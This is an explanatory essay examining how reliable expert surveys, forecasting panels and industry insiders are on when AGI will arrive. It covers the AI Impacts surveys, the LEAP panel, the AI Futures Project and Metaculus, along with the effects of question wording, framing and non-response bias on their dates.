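# How Far Expert Surveys and Insider Opinion Can Be Trusted on When AGI Will Arrive

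## The main forecasts and who made them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. There is no established theory for working out how far AI is from that point, so estimates of when it will arrive come mainly from human judgment. The dates quoted in newspapers and policy papers usually come from surveys or from statements by insiders. In the surveys, researchers or practised forecasters answer a fixed list of questions. The insiders work at companies developing the most advanced AI models or belong to the network of researchers and writers around those companies. These dates range from 2027 into the twenty-second century.

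AI already does part of this work better than people do. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In April the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate, and Todd thought they were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. However, AI has not had large effects on economic output or employment. Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take.

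### How to read a forecast of a date

A forecast of an uncertain date spreads probability over many years. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Three points are enough to show its rough shape. Here they are for two invented forecasters:

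| Probability that AGI has arrived | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2029 | by 2042 |
| 50% | by 2047 | by 2047 |
| 90% | by 2095 | by 2053 |

Forecaster A gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 10% chance of arriving only after 2095 or never. A's median year, the year by which a forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2047, so A puts 40% on the years from 2029 to 2047. Forecaster B is far more certain about the timing but has the same median, so a newspaper could run the same headline about either forecast. A government that believed A would want some plans ready by 2029, while one that believed B could reasonably wait.

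The median also differs from the mode, the single year in which a forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive. When a curve has a long tail of late years, as A's does, the mode usually comes well before the median. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, describes the course of events its writers thought most likely. Todd points out that their medians were later.

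*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The question used this term rather than AGI, and defined it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked when this would be possible, whether or not anyone put the machines to use, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The forecast is an average of 1,714 individual probability curves, and the answers behind it ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years ahead. Summarizing the result as "experts expect AGI in 2047" omits most of these details, as well as the median of 2116 from a similar question about occupations, which went to other respondents in the same survey.

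News coverage simplifies these forecasts further. VentureBeat's headline gave a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks "in 20 years", while the 10% chance within three years appeared only in the body of the article.

How much to trust such percentages depends on the forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them will happen. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so we can learn very little about calibration from its date. If it came in 2029, forecaster A's 10% would look low, but about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. Evidence of calibration has to come from other predictions with nearer deadlines.

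### Who makes the forecasts

Published AI researchers supply the dates that journalists and officials quote most. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked them the same core questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The paper on the first round was the sixteenth "most discussed" in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Respondents qualify by having recently published at a leading AI conference or journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six such venues the previous year, and roughly 15% of those it reached answered.

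The median forecast for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 survey, which put it at 2061, and the 2022 survey, which put it at 2060 (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), an early write-up, gave 2059). It then fell thirteen years to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after some fifteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on six venues rather than two, but this does not seem to explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The survey also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for FAOL has varied more, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

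The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts posted the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, by Todd's account, and that answer already looked out of date within weeks of publication.

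Other surveys mix several kinds of expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, and its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. LEAP puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The panel includes superforecasters for their skill at prediction, and many know no more about AI than other well-informed people.

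In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group gave an 80% chance. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

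Participants on public forecasting sites select themselves. In February 2026, Metaculus, the best known of these sites, put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, based on nearly 2,000 forecasts. These figures come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes AI risk seriously. The review criticises the Metaculus definition of AGI as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition requires general robotic skill, which an AI able to do any remote job might lack, but it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

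Leaders of AI companies give earlier dates. 80,000 Hours summarised their position at the start of 2025 as AGI in two to five years, usually without a clear definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counted leaders of frontier laboratories among the credible forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years (2027 to 2030).

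Their employees seem to share the outlook, at least at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff, compared with 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, compared with 5% of American workers, expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are about particular abilities and don't give a date for AGI, but they are hard to reconcile with a median forecast in the middle of the century.

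The last group is the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders, forecasters and writers concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Its forecast dates are now the earliest. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean, roughly, that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They put the probability that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

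Three months earlier, even the team member who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The team changed its forecast mostly in response to an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research.

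Others in the same circles changed their minds in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) collects several of these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The post also has a section on the many sceptics.

These groups overlap. LEAP's experts include people from industry. Todd, who writes about AGI for a readership close to the safety community, sits on the LEAP panel. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also helped lead Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters that in 2023 gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Two forecasts that agree may therefore be less independent than they appear.

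### The dates side by side

The table lists each source's median year for AGI or its closest equivalent. For company leaders, it instead lists the range of years they name, since they seldom give probabilities.

| Who | When | How many | Event | Median year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2016 | 352 | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | June–August 2022 | 738 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
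| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | nearly 2,000 forecasts | AGI, including robotic skill | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Some leaders of AI companies | early 2026 | a handful | AGI, loosely defined | 2027–2030 (range) | Sarma and colleagues |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | over 200, with the superforecasters | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
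| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | as above | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 6 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | around 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

The LEAP rows need a small correction before they can be compared with the others, because the experts' probabilities are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Their curve passes 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI does arrive this century gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This makes the date for even odds more than five years later, moving it from 2050 to the late 2050s. The estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

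Most of these forecasts have moved earlier over time. 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and Sarma and colleagues saw the same trend in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But some forecasts have also moved later at times. The Metaculus median moved later by two years in the year before February 2026, and the researchers' date for FAOL moved later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier again.

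The forecasts differ partly because they concern different kinds of AI and were made at different times. An AI that replaces AI researchers may well arrive before one that can do every job, and a forecast from 2023 could not take account of what happened in 2026. But those differences cannot explain everything in the table. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would beat a very good professional at most desk work by 2039. Half a year later, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat the best experts at virtually everything before 2028, even though this is in most respects a higher bar.

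The METR estimate came out between the two and may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Averaging the column of dates would not settle which one to plan around, because it would combine forecasts of different events and give six authors the same weight as 2,778 people.

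## What the question asked

The wording of a question can alone change a forecast by decades. The clearest evidence comes from a single survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It randomly assigned some respondents a question about HLMI and others a question about FAOL, and the median answers were 2047 and 2116. Because the assignment was random, the 69-year gap must come almost entirely from the difference between the questions.

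### Every task and every occupation

The two definitions, which Grace and colleagues print in full, have most of their wording in common.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What unaided machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| How well | Better and more cheaply than people | The same |
| What to leave out | Work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service | The same |
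| Possible or in use | Possible | Possible |
| Assumption about science | No major disruption | None stated |
| Questions leading up to it | None about occupations | Four named occupations, then a job likely to be among the last to go |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Neither definition exempts physical work, so both need robots that can wire a house or operate on a patient.

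An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, or are very close to it. If one event implies another, it can't be more likely than the other, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI to have arrived by any given year. The survey's averages break this rule by a wide margin. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original calculation and found that the FAOL curve reaches 20% only in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has already passed 50%.

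The gap also appeared in earlier rounds, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but they mention several differences between the questions that might matter. The published numbers allow a rough test of each.

One possibility is that "task" and "occupation" bring different things to mind. A task sounds short and well defined, like translating a page, while an occupation suggests years of work with colleagues, unusual cases and blame when something goes wrong. A respondent could easily expect AI to do every task in a job long before it can do the job itself. People don't always read survey questions literally, so respondents may overlook that "every task" includes coordinating the other tasks.

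Other answers in the same survey support this. The forecasts for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the forecast for HLMI, although HLMI would cover everything a surgeon does. The forecast for solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics was also later, and since that is a task, the word "occupation" can't be the whole explanation. Many respondents probably took HLMI to mean something like "AI about as capable as a person" and did not check it against the hardest cases.

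The instruction about science is another possible explanation. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Those who got the FAOL question could allow for wars, bans or economic collapse. Suppose this were the only difference, so that both groups had the same dates in mind for both events, but the FAOL group allowed for a disruption that ends progress for good. The FAOL probability in any year would then equal the HLMI probability times the chance of no such disruption. In Adamczewski's rerun, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, the same year the FAOL curve reaches 50%. The chance of no such disruption would therefore have to be 50/80, or 62.5%, leaving a 37.5% chance that science breaks down permanently.

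That is very pessimistic for a group in which most people thought advanced AI more likely to turn out well than badly. It also doesn't fit the earlier years. With HLMI at 50% in 2047, FAOL should be at about 31%, but it is still below 20%. The instruction may explain some of the gap in the far future, but it explains the gap over the next few decades poorly.

The questions asked before FAOL are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. Respondents first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just answered 2150 for judges can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question didn't prompt people to think of the hardest case. This difference could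 account for a large part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the 2023 data, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had gone through the same sequence. Finding out would require an experiment that gave some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier ones, or asked the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

Articles that give a date from this survey nearly always give the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had already warned that a timeline based only on HLMI would probably be early compared with an overall estimate, because FAOL had drawn much later answers in 2016.

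Surveys that use the term "HLMI" don't always define it the same way. A 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues changed the definition, so AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

### Possible, whether or not anyone uses it

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For the survey's 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

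Folding laundry was one of the 39 tasks. It counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a machine that folds as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. The laboratory doesn't have to build the machine, and no shop has to buy one. The task may therefore become feasible years before anyone outside the field notices a difference. The date can also be hard to check afterwards, because a task might already be feasible even if nobody has tried to build a machine for it.

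The definitions of HLMI and FAOL don't include the one-year rule, but they do include cost. A machine that outperformed every surgeon at ten times the price would not qualify. The 2047 forecast is for when the technology becomes possible, not for when it causes mass unemployment. Laws, habits, existing contracts and the time it takes to build robots would all delay the effects on jobs, and respondents were told to disregard these factors. A finance ministry that wants a date for the effects has to add its own estimate of the delay.

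### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It asked half of the respondents in how many years the event would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey.

Answers to both forms of the question are points on the same curve, so the two forms should produce roughly the same curve. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, in 2057. The familiar 2047 figure comes from pooling the two groups.

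The figures of 17 and 34 come from curves that the team fitted to the answers and then averaged. The same effect is visible in the raw answers, before any processing. These are the medians that Adamczewski lists:

| Event | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years; 50% in 20 years; 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years; 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 years |
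| FAOL | 10% in 40 years; 50% in 70 years; 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years; 2% within 20 years; 10% within 50 years |

People asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 20 years. People asked how likely it was within 20 years typically said 30%, and they didn't reach 50% until 40 years. For a 10% chance, the first group said 5 years and the second 10, so asking for probabilities instead of years roughly doubled the forecast time to HLMI at both points.

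FAOL is far later than HLMI in both columns, so the two wording effects are separate and can add up. The typical researcher gives human-level AI a 50% chance within 20 years under the most favourable combination of wordings, but only a 10% chance within 50 years under the least favourable.

(The HLMI question used 40 years as its longest period, where the others used 50. This was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. It can't explain why FAOL looks so much less likely, since a longer period should raise the probability.)

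The effect also appears in forecasts for single jobs. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years framing also produced systematically later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Nobody has shown why. One plausible reason is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that such a year will come, although respondents could write "never" and some did. People may also favor round numbers, and the round numbers for years (10, 20, 50) need not match those for percentages.

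### Whether the answers record a belief

Many respondents may have had no opinion about when HLMI would arrive until they saw the question. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. The team estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey. Around 200 of some 2,750 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell for later years, even though the probability that an event has happened by a given year can't fall as the year gets later.

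Adamczewski notes in a footnote that part of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from the different framings, and that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Adamczewski considers this a rather philosophical point and pools the answers anyway, arguing that all research combines things that differ in some respects. That is a fair defence of pooling, but it is still hard to learn what researchers think from an average that depends on which four wordings the organisers happened to choose.

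Answers to other kinds of question can depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds. The participants were lay people judging very small probabilities, so AI researchers' answers about dates are likely to vary less.

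There is also evidence that the answers are more than noise. The median date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which used the same wording. In 2023, researchers from the two original conferences and researchers from the newly added venues gave HLMI dates that differed by about three months. But this agreement doesn't rule out bias from the wording, because a question that pushes people towards early dates will push similar people the same way each time.

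As a partial check, the same survey also asked researchers how long they had worked in their own area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has come a third of the way, it would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. FAOL might still be the better guide to full automation, since reaching human level in one area of research is much easier than doing every job, but the HLMI answers at least agree with how researchers see the pace of their own work.

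Forecasts of different things were also correlated in another exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Someone can, however, expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI late, because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of the ability to do real work. Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued for timelines of several decades, holds roughly that position.

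On balance, respondents seem to have a real but vague sense of how near human-level AI is, which they turn into a number on the spot, influenced by the question's wording. If so, changes between rounds are more trustworthy than any single date, as long as the questions stay the same. The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 meets that condition. Even the framing that gave the later date in 2023, at 34 years, was below the 37 years that the two framings gave together in 2022. The survey can't show whether 2040, 2057 or 2116 best summarizes what researchers believed.

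### LEAP's definition of AGI

LEAP's AGI question of spring 2026 was more specific. It measured AI against 90th-percentile professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard would not rise as people learned to work with AI. The 90% requirement applied separately to every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that handled 99% of the work of accountants and programmers but only 85% of the work of judges would fail.

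Other parts of the definition are more lenient than HLMI's. Physical work doesn't count, the AI can be unable to do a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it can cost up to five times as much as a person. But it has to be commercially available, whereas HLMI only had to be possible. Most of these differences should make LEAP's AGI arrive sooner than HLMI. Yet the LEAP experts' median was 2050, three years later than the 2023 researchers' date for HLMI, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The main reason may be that the groups contain different people. Still, readers can't tell which forecast will be earlier just by comparing definitions.

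In a footnote to the announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a second definition of AGI, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall could leave out whole occupations. The fuller definition in the main text is the better one to quote with the 2050 figure.

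The panel estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists, so its forecast is only indirectly about whether one does. This lets the forecast be settled even if people still disagree about whether some AI really does 90% of a lawyer's tasks. But it makes the date depend on the panelists' judgment. They might take several years to accept that AGI had arrived, or an impressive product might persuade them too early. For the later dates, someone would also have to keep a panel going into the 2060s.

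Then there is the condition that the panel reaches this verdict before 2100, which moves the date for even odds from 2050 to the late 2050s. A closer estimate is the year *t* in which

0.8 × (chance of AGI by *t*, if it comes before 2100) = 0.5.

The chance in brackets must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, which suggests 2057 or 2058. The curve is probably flattening by then, since it takes 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 to rise from 50% to 75%. This would make the date slightly earlier, so 2057 is a reasonable figure. Leaving out the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were.

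The result is still approximate, and three invented experts show how combining separate medians can go wrong:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 99% | 50% | about 50% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | about 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the true median of the last column is about 50%. The institute could avoid this mismatch by multiplying each panelist's numbers first and then taking the median.

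### The dispute over "rapid" progress

An earlier LEAP question shows how badly a forecast that depends on judges can be misreported. In 2025 the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the panel had answered a different question. The pseudonymous blogger titotal analysed the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

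The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030, which is a forecast of a vote share. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory is almost certain, so a reader can't work out the chance of victory from the share. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing a third question, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

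In titotal's example, an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time but wrongly declare it 20% of the time when progress had been slower. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the question is about the share of votes, the best answer depends on how the organisers score it. Under squared error, which the institute used, the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, which titotal puts at about 35%. Under absolute error, it is the median outcome, about 20%. The same belief can therefore produce quite different answers, and few panelists are likely to have done this algebra in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, one of the superforecasters, said afterwards that he had misread it.

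Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and that the panel is a more reliable judge than any one member. Karger added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful estimate of how the others will vote. titotal replied that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The post suggests asking for the plain probability first and adding questions that can be scored. Karger also pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings each had other support, and titotal accepted that.

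The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Citing the figure as the probability of rapid progress repeats the original mistake. It may not be a clean estimate of the vote share either, because it is unclear which question people thought they were answering.

Bouchard also objected that the original report left out the words "best matching". They matter because a panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario, or more than the rapid one, still had to pick one of the three. The institute agreed to restore them. Bouchard's other objection was that the slow scenario assumed too much progress for the lower end of the scale. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Calling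 that much progress "slow" could lead people to expect more.

Bouchard's own forecast has held up poorly outside robotics. Bouchard put the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at less than one in a thousand. In that scenario AI still rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and by autumn 2026 AI had gone well beyond that in mathematics. But the objection to the wording doesn't depend on who was right about AI, and measuring the wording's effect would take an experiment with differently labelled scenarios.

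The Forecasting Research Institute still uses scenarios. Many questions in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) ask for the chance of some harm under a particular course of AI progress. The 2026 AGI question improves on the disputed one because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict rather than a share of votes. It still measures what a panel will say, not whether AGI has arrived. Over 74 years the difference may be small, since the judges would have plenty of time to notice AGI. It could matter more for a forecast that AGI will arrive within five years.

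### Answers that contain no date

Some results cited as evidence about timelines come from questions that didn't mention time. A common example is a poll published with AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in companies.

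The poll asked whether current approaches will be enough to reach AGI, though people often use the 76% to argue that AGI is far away. A researcher could think that current approaches will fall short and also expect someone to find the missing idea within three years. Another could think that current approaches will be enough, but only after thirty years of building data centres. The poll would count the first as a sceptic, even though that researcher expects AGI sooner. Scepticism about current methods probably does go with later dates, but the poll can't show how closely.

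The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. AI systems in early 2025 already combined language models with search, outside tools and further training on reasoning problems, and developers keep changing the mixture. Some respondents may have been thinking of larger versions of the same models, and others of the whole direction of research. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the question to language models, although the survey asked about "current approaches".

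Statements by company leaders often have the opposite fault of giving a date without defining the event. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more specific that August, describing a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, perhaps in five to ten years. Neither specified a level of performance, a cost or a way to judge whether the prediction had come true. In 2029 Altman could call OpenAI's best model AGI, a critic could list what it still can't do, and the original prediction would not help anyone decide who was right.

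## Who answered the survey

AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey, about 15% of those it reached. News reports treat their forecasts as the opinion of the whole field, which is fair only if the other 85% would have answered similarly.

### How AI Impacts recruited them

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This gave them about 21,800 names, and they didn't handpick the experts. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work, which left 18,459 people who could have replied. Each got a private link, so the survey couldn't easily spread among friends with similar views.

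The team announced the survey by email in early October 2023, then tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Most people received their invitation on 15 October and four reminders before the survey closed on the 24th. The emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but they included links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could find out more.

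Of the people invited, 3,270 opened the survey, and 492 of those left without answering anything. The other 15,189 never opened it, and they make up 97% of the non-respondents. The topic, the sender or the memory of an earlier round may have put some of them off, but the questions could not have.

### Why each question has fewer answers

The survey had 2,778 respondents, but the HLMI question has 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question has 774, mainly because the survey software showed people different questions at random to keep the survey short. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped question, which asked in how many years machines could do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate. The team also discarded some answers about dates because they were incomplete or contradicted themselves, but these were less than 8% of the total.

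Random assignment makes the results less precise without biasing them. If the sample were otherwise perfect, the margin of error for a result of 50% would be about 2.4 percentage points with 1,714 people and about 3.5 with 774.

### What non-response can do to a forecast

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Suppose half of the respondents give HLMI at least even odds by 2047, but only 40% of the non-respondents would. The figure for everyone is then

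0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%,

so the survey is 8.5 points too high. In general,

error = share who didn't respond × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure).

The number of respondents doesn't appear in this formula. If AI Impacts had written to 200,000 people and 15% had answered, it would have had 30,000 responses and a margin of error of about half a point, but its figure would still have been 8.5 points too high. A higher response rate would reduce the error only gradually. With the same ten-point gap, the figure would be 7 points too high at a 30% response rate and 4 points too high at 60%.

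Without any information about the non-respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. To judge which values in that range are plausible, we can calculate how much more likely one group would have to be to respond. For the true figure to be 41.5%, people who expect HLMI early would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. For it to be 25%, they would have to be three times as likely.

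A commenter under AI Impacts' announcement of the results did similar arithmetic for the extinction questions and thought a factor of three implausible, because the invitation revealed so little and even the largest differences between demographic groups were only a factor of around 1.5. If 1.5 is also a reasonable upper limit for dates, the true figure in the example could be as low as 40%.

The same formula works for the average probability, which the published curve shows. That curve rises by about two points a year in the two decades before 2047 and by about half a point a year in the six decades after. Lowering it by 8.5 points would move the median year for HLMI from 2047 to between the early 2050s and the mid-2060s. This error would be large, but similar in size to the 17-year gap between the two framings and far smaller than the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

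Nonresponse should distort changes between rounds less than it distorts the results of a single round. In 2022, 17% of those contacted responded. If respondents and nonrespondents differed by ten points in both years, the error would have been 8.3 points in 2022 and 8.5 in 2023, which hardly affects the comparison. This assumes that the same sort of people responded each time. That may not be true, since only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023.

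### What the checks can show

The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see how they differed.

| Group | How often they responded | Their dates for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported |
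| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the base rate | No significant difference |
| People from Asia | 84% of the base rate | 11 years sooner, for those with an undergraduate degree from Asia |

Too few people who studied in Asia responded, which makes the published date slightly too late. They gave about 39% of the HLMI answers from people whose region of study is known, and would have given about 46% if they had responded at the base rate. Giving another 7% of the weight to this group, whose date is 11 years sooner, would bring the overall date forward by less than a year. Women are only about one in ten of the researchers, so their underrepresentation can't change the date much either.

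The shortage of people from industry is harder to dismiss, since they are more likely to have seen unreleased models. The lack of a significant difference in dates is only weak reassurance. For example, when Grace and colleagues compared dates by citation count, each group had 53 to 63 people, and groups that small could differ by many years without the difference being statistically significant.

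We can also learn only a limited amount about researchers' views from their public profiles. A researcher who thinks HLMI is ten years away may have the same gender, employer and citation count as one who thinks the idea is nonsense.

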